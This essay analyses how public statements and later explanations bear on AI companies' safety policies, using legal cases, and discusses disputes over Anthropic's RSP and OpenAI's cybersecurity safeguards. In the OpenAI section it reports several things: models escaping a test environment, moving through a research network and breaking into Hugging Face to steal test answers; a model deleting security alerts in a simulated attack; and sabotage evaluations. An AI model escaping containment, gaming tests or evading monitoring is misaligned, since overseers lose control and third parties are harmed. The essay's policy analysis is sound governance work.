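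Only part of Karnofsky's account was public in 2023. His interest in regulation was known by then, and readers of METR's introduction knew that its authors did not want careful developers to fall behind careless ones. He explained later how he ranked the goals, with a voluntary pause outside the core. In the first lines of its launch post, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "to help us manage the risks of developing increasingly capable AI systems", which is a more immediate purpose than any of Karnofsky's. A rule that stops a company from training a model it can't secure serves that purpose directly, whether or not any government copies the rule.

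### How Google DeepMind introduced its framework

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced a policy for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with the same if-then structure as Anthropic's. But they called the framework "exploratory" and wrote that "we expect it to evolve significantly" as the company learned from using it, understood the risks better, and worked with others in industry, academia and government. They said only that they aimed to have the first version fully in place by early 2025.

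They were just as cautious about what would happen if tests showed a model approaching a dangerous threshold, and did not promise to stop training. The company's plan for protecting the model would take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", and they noted that stronger protections might slow innovation and limit access. The commitments they wrote about were Google's general AI Principles.

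*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out at the start that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and that it did not tie particular protections to particular test results in advance. Anthropic's policy had received a warmer response, and someone who reposted its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the company for "making good commitments". Anthropic got credit in 2023 for a firmness that it later found too burdensome.

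If Google DeepMind had later rewritten its framework as thoroughly as Anthropic rewrote the RSP, critics could have called the new version weak, but they would have struggled to call it a betrayal. The launch post would have been evidence for the company, because Dragan and colleagues had told readers from the start to expect large changes as the company learned more. But that warning would not have covered relaxing protections because a competitor was ahead.

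## Whose words count as the company's

Dragan, King and Dafoe clearly spoke for Google DeepMind when they announced its framework. Many of the statements in the dispute over Anthropic are harder to attribute, and the three views differ on whose statements count. If explanations are part of the promise, anyone whom outsiders reasonably took to be speaking for Anthropic could help determine what the RSP meant. If the text alone counts, only the board that approved it could do so. If the authors' purpose governs, the policy's designers have the best claim to say what it meant, including those who, like Karnofsky, did not work for the company at the time.

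### Commitment and evidence

Someone may quote an explanation as a commitment that binds the company because the speaker made it. Or they may quote it as evidence of how informed people understood the policy's text at the time. In that case, only the text binds the company, and the explanation helps show what the text requires.

In the earlier example, an imaginary company promised testing by "outside experts". A month after the launch, its head of testing writes on a forum that her views are her own, but that nobody on the payroll will take part. She has no power to promise this. Two years later, the company says everyone always understood "outside" to mean outside the team that built the model. Her post is still evidence against that claim, because the person in charge of the tests evidently didn't understand the word that way.

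Only someone with authority to speak for the company can make a commitment on its behalf, but evidence of what a policy meant can come from anyone who knew it well and had no strong reason to distort the truth, even a critic or a rival. Such evidence has a narrower use, because it can only help readers choose between meanings that the policy's wording allows.

A personal disclaimer therefore weakens a statement much more as a commitment than as evidence of what a policy meant. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Hubinger writes that his posts "do not represent Anthropic's positions, policies, strategies, or opinions". The disclaimer is undated, so readers in October 2023 may not have seen it. His 2023 comment on when "Anthropic commits to pausing" appears under the same profile, as does a later one that refers to "our ASL-4 thresholds". The disclaimer is a good reason not to treat these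 remarks as promises by Anthropic, but it gives little reason to doubt that he knew what the policy said, since he had helped to draft it. Habryka has pointed out that another Anthropic employee marked the 2023 comment with an "agree" reaction. Neither employee could bind the company, but the comment and the reaction are some evidence of how its staff read the policy.

Lawyers are used to treating disclaimers this way. Burrows (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, began his talk *Some Issues on Statutory Interpretation* by stressing that the views were his alone and no guide to how he would decide a case. The talk binds no court, but a barrister about to argue the same points in front of him would have strong reason to read it.

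### The Nuclear Tests cases

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. France refused to take part. While the cases were pending, French officials made a series of statements about future tests, some firmer than others:

- On 8 June 1974 the president's office said that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests.
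- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July the president told a press conference he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to ensure this.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the United Nations that France had taken steps to test underground from the next year.
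- On 11 October the defence minister told a press conference twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. Someone remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events", and he agreed that he had not.

The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia's attorney-general had thought otherwise, telling the Australian Senate in September that France was still reserving the right to test. The court reasoned that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. Whether the declaration is spoken or written makes no essential difference.

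The court gave most weight to the president's words because of his office. It read his and his ministers' statements as a whole, and concluded that any qualification in the phrase "in the normal course of events" no longer applied. It said France "was bound to assume" that other states might rely on its announcements.

The judges also held that when a state makes a statement that limits its own freedom of action, "a restrictive interpretation is called for". France was bound only by what it had publicly said, but the court would not assume that France had kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

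In *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, turned this reasoning into ten Guiding Principles. A declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific and comes from someone with the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office, and other officials may have it within their own fields. Interpreters should look first at the text, then at the context and circumstances, and should read the declaration narrowly if its scope is in doubt. They should also consider how others reacted. A state may not revoke its declaration arbitrarily, and whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about revocation, how far others relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Commission conceded that it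 is often hard to tell whether a state is bound by the intention it expressed or by the expectations it raised.

A safety policy is also a public declaration that nobody else has to accept, and under this model a chief executive's speech could commit a company although he signed nothing. The model also suggests reading official statements together. When Anthropic told the British government about its pause commitment, it left out the word "implies", much as the French minister left out "in the normal course of events". But the minister confirmed the omission when someone raised it, and without an exchange like that, it is risky to infer much from a missing word.

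The comparison has two serious weaknesses. France's statements created an obligation, while a launch explanation describes a document that has its own terms. Anthropic also published an amendment procedure on the first day, but France had said nothing about changing its position.

There is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the judgment. Finding a promise let the court close the case without deciding whether the tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the judges chose not to confront that issue, and that France might have ignored a ruling against it. This may help explain why the court found a firm undertaking in statements that Australia, the country most eager for one, had thought too weak, even though the court itself had called for restrictive interpretation.

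### Pepper v Hart

A British tax case is closer to the problem of launch explanations than the Nuclear Tests cases are, because it was about a minister's statement of what a text meant. In the Nuclear Tests cases there was no earlier document to explain.

Teachers at a fee-paying school could send their sons there at a reduced price, and the tax authority wanted to tax the benefit. A 1976 law valued this benefit at the expense "incurred in or in connection with" providing it. The tax would be small if that meant the extra cost of teaching one more boy, since the sons took places that would otherwise have been empty, but large if it meant a share of the cost of running the whole school. While the bill was going through Parliament, the minister responsible had told members that the charge for teachers would be "very small indeed". But British courts did not generally consult parliamentary debates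 to interpret laws.

In *Pepper (Inspector of Taxes) v Hart* (1992), a majority of the judges in the House of Lords relaxed that rule. An official summary in Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary proceedings, gives their three conditions. The legislation must be ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurdity. The statement must come from a minister or another promoter of the bill (someone who put it forward), and it must be clear. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, said he decided for the teachers because of the debates and would otherwise have decided for the tax authority.

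He thought it fair to attribute the minister's view to Parliament because members had asked about this point and dropped the matter once they had their answer. The government's lawyer objected that ministers offer explanations to persuade, often in a hurry. Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, would also have decided for the teachers, but he dissented on the use of debates because he feared that lawyers would have to search them in almost every case, at great expense.

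The three conditions would exclude much of what people quote about the RSP. Version 1.0 clearly contained a commitment to pause, so no explanation is needed to establish that. The text is less clear about what could justify an amendment, but the launch post doesn't address this and so fails the third condition. A researcher's forum comment would probably fail the second condition, unless the company had chosen the researcher to present the policy.

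The timing also differs. Members of Parliament heard the minister before they passed the law, but the public read Anthropic's launch post after the board had approved the RSP. The counterpart of the minister's assurance would be whatever the drafters told the board before it voted.

A launch post is more like the explanatory notes that British civil servants write to explain Acts to the public. Parliament never approves these notes. Burrows argues that judges should still consider them, even those that appear after the Act has passed, and give them whatever weight they deserve, because their writers usually worked on the policy. The UK Supreme Court was more cautious in *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), a case about a £973 fee for children applying to register as British citizens. Lord Hodge gave such material a secondary role and held that it can't displace clear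 words, partly because citizens should be able to rely on what they read in an Act. Lady Arden would have given it more influence because it sometimes reveals that seemingly clear words are ambiguous.

Some lawyers have since read *Pepper v Hart* more narrowly. On their reading, courts may hold a government to an assurance when it later argues the opposite, but may not treat the government's wishes as the will of Parliament. Applied to a company, this would make an explanation count more readily against it than for it. Critics could fairly hold it against Anthropic if its staff had described the RSP as firmer than it was, but Anthropic could not use staff remarks that described the policy as looser to avoid what the text required.

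### Apparent authority

Courts in commercial cases often have to decide whether an employee's words count as the employer's. Customers can't inspect a shop manager's contract before they accept a refund from him. If the owner has secretly forbidden refunds, the refund will usually still bind her, because she made him the manager.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, calls this apparent authority. An agent has it when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for someone else (the principal) and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning what the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

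An Anthropic employee therefore could not acquire authority by sounding sure of himself. It would matter more whether the company had sent him to present the RSP at events or told job candidates to take their questions to him. Merely employing him shows little, because outsiders can infer from a researcher's job title that he probably understands the policy, but not that he can speak for the board.

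Apparent authority is better suited to a researcher's explanations of the RSP than to additions. Anyone who knew that changes needed the board's approval couldn't reasonably think a researcher could add a term in casual conversation, but they could reasonably think he was in a position to tell them what the existing terms meant and how seriously the company took them.

Apparent authority was also designed for dealings between particular people. The Ninth Circuit requires a claimant to have relied on the principal's conduct and been harmed as a result, and most people who read a forum thread about the RSP did not rely on it and were not harmed. The doctrine fits best when a recruiter answers a candidate's question and the candidate then takes the job. Quietly changing the recruiter's instructions inside the company might not end the recruiter's apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's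 rules, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe in it.

### Ranking five speakers

The ranking below assumes that each speaker said clearly in autumn 2023 that Anthropic would stop training if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did.

| Rank | Speaker | As a commitment by the company | As evidence of how informed people read the policy |
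|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company post | Strong | Strong |
| 2 | Chief executive at a public event | Fairly strong | Moderate |
| 3 | Drafter writing under a disclaimer | Weak | Strong |
| 4 | Outside co-author | None, unless the company adopts the statement | Moderate |
| 5 | Unnamed staff in private | Weak, and only towards the listener | Weak alone, stronger if many accounts agree |

A company's post ranks first because the company chose the words and published them under its own name. If it doesn't want readers to rely on a post, it can say so, as the UK Supreme Court does in a note on its press summaries, which states that they are not part of the court's reasons and that only the full judgment is authoritative. Anthropic's response to the British government ranks with its launch post, and perhaps deserves more weight, because officials might have based policy on it.

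Like the French president, the chief executive speaks for his organisation as part of his job. He could not change the RSP alone, but such a limit doesn't always protect an organisation from what its leaders say. The International Law Commission describes a note from Colombia's foreign minister about Venezuela's sovereignty over a group of islands. The note was void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make the commitment, yet Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally. Anthropic is in a better position because it had told the public about the board's role. Prepared remarks at a summit also deserve more weight than an answer on a podcast, because people are less precise in conversation. Informal remarks can still count, since the French statements included a television interview, but a cautious reader resolves doubts about them in the company's favour.

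Hubinger, the drafter, ranks third overall as a source, but he may be the best one on a detailed question, because the launch post is short and he was answering people who had asked exactly when Anthropic would pause. His comments are less useful where he was defending RSPs in general, and he had an interest in making the policy look good.

METR, the outside adviser on the first RSP, had a role roughly like that of the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms and often drafts bills for them. Burrows recounts a 1975 case in which one judge, Viscount Dilhorne, thought the weight of the Commission's material should depend on how closely it matched the final Act. The same approach works well for METR's introduction, which is useful evidence about the if-then structure Anthropic adopted but poor evidence about competitors, because Anthropic left METR's escape clause out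 of version 1.0. A company can give such a document more weight by endorsing it, though a link like the one in OpenAI's beta framework is much weaker than an endorsement.

Private remarks come last because the public can't read them and nobody can check the wording. The International Law Commission treats an assurance at a private meeting between two states as a matter between those states, and a similar approach seems right for companies. A recruiter's assurance might give one candidate a strong claim, and could even matter more to that candidate than the chief executive's statements, without changing what the RSP meant for everyone else.

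If a researcher's forum comment could bind Anthropic, the company would sensibly forbid such comments, and outsiders would learn less about its policy. An earlier document of the International Law Commission records the similar concern that states should be able to make statements "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments". Treating staff comments as evidence rather than commitments avoids most of this problem, although the ranking may seem too generous to companies, whose staff can make a policy sound firm without committing their employer to anything.

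### Silence and correction

The ranking would change if the company knew that people had misunderstood its policy and did nothing. Under the American Law Institute's rules, someone can be liable for a transaction they never authorised if they knew others believed the transaction was theirs and might act on that belief, but took no reasonable steps to correct them. The misled person must have had good reason to act and have lost something by doing so. California law, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, similarly covers authority that a principal "causes or allows" someone to believe an agent has, on purpose or through carelessness.

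If Anthropic's leaders knew in 2024 that employees were telling people the RSP bound the company to the mast, their knowledge would help the critics whether or not they agreed with the employees. If they disagreed, they should have corrected the claim, and their silence would give the employees' assurances almost as much weight as a company post, at least for people who acted on them. If they agreed, they had nothing to correct, but the assurances would be excellent evidence of how the company itself understood its policy.

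Anthropic's best reply would be that its leaders didn't know how employees were describing the policy. Hubinger's comments were public and at least one colleague agreed with them, but that shows only what some employees knew. An internal message warning leaders that staff were overselling the policy would be far stronger evidence that the leaders knew, as would a letter in which an outsider asked the company whether the staff's descriptions were right.

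An employee's overstatement of company policy deserves little weight as a commitment if the company corrects it promptly. After *Pepper v Hart*, the British government reminded its departments that ministers' statements about bills now mattered more. According to Hansard (1996), its practice was to correct any mistake on the official record as quickly as possible, while Parliament was still considering the bill. A company could do the same by replying in the thread where the employee made the remark. If it replied within a few days, few people would have had time to act on the mistake.

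## Explanations given at adoption against those given when a rule becomes costly

Two statements by the same speaker about the same rule can deserve different weight because of when the speaker made them. A company that explains its policy in the week of the launch seldom knows which reading will suit it later, but once a model has triggered the rule, the company knows.

### Why the date matters

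When the imaginary company promised thirty days of testing by "outside experts", it did not know whether the phrase would ever cause it trouble. If a reporter had asked on launch day whether employees from another department could do the testing, the company would have had little reason to give a misleading answer. A year later, with a model running late and a competitor about to release its own, the company would have a strong reason to do so.

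Invented numbers show how much the timing of an explanation can matter. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that the company meant the strict reading, under which no employee may test, and a 50% chance that it meant the loose one. If asked on launch day, a company that meant the loose reading would say so 90% of the time, and one that meant the strict reading would carelessly give the loose answer 5% of the time. A loose answer then makes the odds 18 to 1, or about 95%, that the company meant the loose reading. Once the strict reading has become a burden, a company that meant it might give the loose answer 45% of the time, because it is tempted to or because it honestly misremembers what it meant. If a company that meant the loose reading would still say so 90% of the time, the same answer makes the odds only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

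So a late explanation is only weak evidence, because the company might well have given it whether or not it was true. The example also suggests that the date matters mostly as a clue to motive. A late statement can be better evidence than an early one if it goes against the company's interests. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it regardless of what other developers did. This made its own retreat look larger, which is a good reason to believe the statement.

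Early explanations are biased too, because a launch is when a company most wants credit from regulators, recruits and the press, and a firm promise requires almost nothing of it until a model triggers the rule. This gives the speaker some reason to make the rule sound stricter than it is. An early statement is most trustworthy when it admits a limit, as METR did when it published its escape clause a week after Anthropic's launch. An early boast is less reliable evidence of what the drafters meant, but it is still good evidence of what the public heard, and a company that oversold its policy has little basis for complaining that people believed it.

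Often there is no early explanation, because nobody had thought of the question. Readers then have to choose between a late explanation and the rule's text alone.

### Late explanations in law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has the best-known rules on this. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes side agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and documents that one party produced then and the others accepted. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. Article 32 treats negotiating drafts and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion as secondary. An interpreter may use them to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to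 determine it if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Under treaty law, early material therefore doesn't automatically carry more weight, and a later agreement can count for more than an earlier draft. The parties made the treaty together, so they can decide together what it means. One state's later statement defending its own conduct doesn't have the same authority. A company explaining its own safety policy is in much the same position, because no other party has agreed to the explanation. The closest equivalent to later practice under a treaty would be a company publicly applying its rule in the same way to several models, without objection.

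American courts are stricter about later explanations of statutes. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who had seizures after a routine vaccination sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design. A 1986 law protected manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects, and the parties disagreed about whether this ruled out all claims about design. The parents relied partly on a 1987 report in which a House committee said the law had not settled the matter. Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to consider it. He called post-enactment legislative history "a contradiction in terms", because nobody who voted in 1986 could have learned anything from a report written a year later, and the people who wrote it might not have been the people who voted.

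Sotomayor dissented, pointing out that the law's main provisions could not take effect until Congress funded the compensation scheme. Congress did so in 1987, in the legislation that the report accompanied, so in her view the explanation came before the bargain was complete.

Her dissent raises a useful question about safety policies: which event must an explanation come before? If only the board's approval matters, even a launch post is late. But people start to rely on a policy after it is published, so an explanation published with it, or soon after, can still affect what they do. An explanation published once the rule has begun to bind is too late for anyone who has already acted.

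*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) fits companies better than either of these, because it concerned an author's reading of its own rule. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had won disability benefits but wanted them backdated to his first claim in the 1980s. The outcome depended on what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records in one of its regulations. American courts had long deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. The Supreme Court kept that practice but limited it to cases where a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation and still finds the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, be based on its expertise, and reflect its "fair and considered judgment".

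That last condition excludes a "convenient litigating position" and a rationalisation that the agency produces to defend something it has already done. Courts should also refuse to defer to a new reading that causes "unfair surprise", most obviously when the agency has replaced one view of its rule with another. A reading that fails these tests may still be right, but the judge decides what the words mean without giving the agency's view extra weight for having written the rule.

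### The cybersecurity rule in OpenAI's framework

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The company was more careful in the safety report it published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI said there that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

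This put into effect, for the first time, one row of a table in the April 2025 framework:

| Column | What OpenAI wrote for High cybersecurity capability, in summary |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities |
| Risk | Malicious users could carry out many more attacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get round OpenAI's own sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk |
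| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse, for external deployment; protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment; work on cyberdefence |

The dispute is about the third safeguard. OpenAI wrote that it would require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning large-scale use inside the company, and referred readers to an appendix for examples. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

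On the cyber-alone reading, a model that reaches the High threshold needs these safeguards before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. On the cyber-plus-autonomy reading, it needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defined as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. The readings lead to different requirements for a model that is very good at breaking into computers but tends to lose track of its task after an hour.

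OpenAI's best argument for the second reading is that the condition predates 2026. The words "in conjunction with" were in the table's risk column from the start. OpenAI headed the next column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in the row that misalignment safeguards address is the one that depends on autonomy. The framework's procedure also supports this reading, because OpenAI said it would choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment. If a model can't act alone for long enough to cause the harm, there may be nothing to guard against.

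But OpenAI put no condition about long-range autonomy in the safeguards column, though it put other conditions there. The column requires protection against misuse "for external deployment" and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. A drafter limiting requirements so carefully could easily have added a few words about autonomy. OpenAI also wrote, before the table, that systems crossing a High threshold must have safeguards, and it defined the threshold without mentioning long-range autonomy.

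Two other passages make the cyber-alone reading more likely. OpenAI listed "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. A developer would use that argument in a safeguards report to show that it had met the requirement, and would hardly need to if a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied. OpenAI also classed long-range autonomy as a Research Category, a group of abilities that either needed more study before anyone could measure them rigorously or did not cause direct harm by themselves. It would be odd to make a mandatory protection depend on an ability the company could not yet measure well.

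OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy in its table of Research Categories is less clear. The entry suggests requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked area. If that applies to models with long-range autonomy, a model that also has High cybersecurity capability already needs a report, and the cybersecurity row adds little on OpenAI's reading. The row does set a standard and specify internal deployment, though, and OpenAI called the entries in the Research Categories table only potential responses.

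The cyber-alone reading is the better one, then, though the other isn't frivolous.

### What OpenAI said in February 2026

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, because readers might think High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the safeguards for internal deployment. It said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were needed when such capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

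OpenAI deserves some credit for raising the problem itself, on the day of the release. But the note is still a later explanation, written when the rule had just become burdensome. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the same section that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. On the cyber-alone reading, it would have needed stronger monitoring, a convincing case based on something else, or tighter limits on its own staff's use of the model.

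OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. It admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. If it had handled autonomy the same way as cybersecurity, it might have had to put the safeguards in place even under its own reading of the policy.

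The system card's results don't settle whether the model had the ability. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI thought suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". In one, it set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. A US government testing centre found that it kept producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by Irregular, an AI security company, and in Irregular's other tests it sometimes broke its instructions by asking for hints or giving up.

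Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was considerably better at sabotage than earlier models, though it rarely acted covertly. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did. However, Apollo's tests were short and the model had been told to commit sabotage, so they don't show that it could have kept up a long campaign on its own.

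### The complaint and the reply

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a new California law had made enforceable. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group also said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law let companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

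OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based that judgement on the stand-in tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI's criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it".

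A court following *Kisor* would begin here, and Calvin is probably too quick. The condition about autonomy is in the same row as the requirement, and a careful reader could wonder how the two fit together. But OpenAI would have trouble at the later steps. Although the system card was an official statement and OpenAI has the relevant expertise, it announced its reading in the document that justified the release, after it had already deployed the model internally. That looks a good deal like defending a decision already made. So OpenAI's authorship of the framework shouldn't give extra weight to its account of what it intended, and its argument about the word "risk-specific" should be judged as if a stranger had made it.

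OpenAI could also have amended the rule earlier. In November 2025, it said in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". If it had reread the row and published an amendment then, nobody could have said that it was changing the rule for a particular model. Even in February, it could have accepted the cyber-alone reading and written a safeguards report arguing that the model lacked autonomy. It would then have had to set out its evidence and the limits of that evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether the case was good enough.

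### What OpenAI said in April 2025

If someone at OpenAI had explained the clause when the framework came out, that explanation would be better evidence of what it meant than anything the company said in February 2026. OpenAI did not explain it in the launch post of 15 April 2025, the obvious place for an explanation. In that post, OpenAI did not mention internal deployment or safeguards against misalignment, and it listed long-range autonomy among the Research Categories without linking it to cybersecurity.

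Two general statements in OpenAI's post are not a sound basis for choosing between the readings, because neither was about this question. OpenAI wrote that its two thresholds "map to specific operational commitments", which sounds like the cyber-alone reading because reaching the threshold is enough. It also wrote that models at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce "the associated risk", which sounds a little like the other reading.

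Statements by staff don't clarify what the clause originally meant either. The Decoder quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's chief of preparedness, on whether safety testing had become too fast. He said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", but this doesn't address internal deployment. In Nolan's report on the dispute, neither OpenAI nor its critics cite any staff post or interview from 2025 about the clause.

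An early outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, comes closer. It describes cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment", which shows that at least one reader had noticed the requirement and thought cybersecurity triggered it. But the sentence compares cybersecurity with the other categories, not with autonomy, so someone who held OpenAI's later view could also have written it.

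OpenAI didn't say at launch whether High capability was sufficient, so nobody can use a launch post to show that it has contradicted itself, and OpenAI can't show that it held its February view the previous April. An internal email or a draft from early 2025 might show this, but only OpenAI could produce one. Until it does, readers have to rely on the policy's wording, which favours the critics' interpretation.

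### California and the Hugging Face incident

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, so no official has ruled on which reading is correct.

In July 2026 the February explanation began to work against OpenAI. The company disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. KQED reported that the models had moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. California didn't act in response to this either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI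 wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which seems to amount to long-range autonomy. Safeguards against misalignment were therefore apparently required on either reading. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, quotes Johnston making this point. Johnston said OpenAI had responded to his group in February by saying the model lacked autonomy, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now".

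His question doesn't establish what protections OpenAI had in place that July, but it shows that an explanation given too late for one case can still be early enough for another. OpenAI's February statement came too late to be strong evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI had made the statement publicly before the incident, so it could not fairly have replied that autonomy had never been the test.

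OpenAI has since given internal deployment more attention. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes OpenAI's work to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring in its account of how OpenAI deploys models internally. OpenAI took longer to make the promised rewording and was still using the April 2025 text on 1 September.

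### Insiders at data-centre companies

A smaller dispute at Anthropic also concerned an interpretation given late, but this time there was an earlier explanation to compare it with. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably violating version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic had promised that models needing ASL-3 security would be highly protected against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams". It ran those models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, most recently, Microsoft. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to steal the weights, the team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines and so could probably succeed.

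He complained that Anthropic's policy required protection the company didn't have. He didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless, and he put the chance of any of the three attempting such a theft within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton added in a brief email that the revision of 14 May 2025 dealt with the concern. Karnofsky also relied on that revision, which had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. He said the last page of the policy showed that the threat Habryka described was out of scope.

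The dispute therefore depended on whether people at a data-centre company could be "insiders". Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought it naturally covered anyone with authorised access, and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. Anthropic's policy also partly supports him, because it defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", without mentioning who employs that person.

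However, the page Karnofsky cited also includes the reasons Anthropic gave when it made the change, and they fit Habryka's reading better. Anthropic said that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. It had defined an insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees". It also had to document, under a separate requirement, how its models would meet the security criteria on partners' premises. Someone who read this in May 2025 would have had little reason to think that the exclusion extended to executives at Google.

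Anthropic's other reason does extend to data-centre staff. It wrote that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. That argument applies equally to theft by Amazon staff and by Anthropic staff. Karnofsky similarly said that his main concern at this level was individual terrorists and small groups. This is a sensible reason for excluding data-centre staff, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had excluded them.

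Karnofsky's position also shifted under questioning. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to systems, which is much wider. Karnofsky then said he had meant authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it differently. He now counted partners' staff with only physical access among the attackers Anthropic had to guard against, and his impression was that it did so successfully. This excluded fewer people than his first reply had suggested, and it left a factual disagreement about how secure the data centres are.

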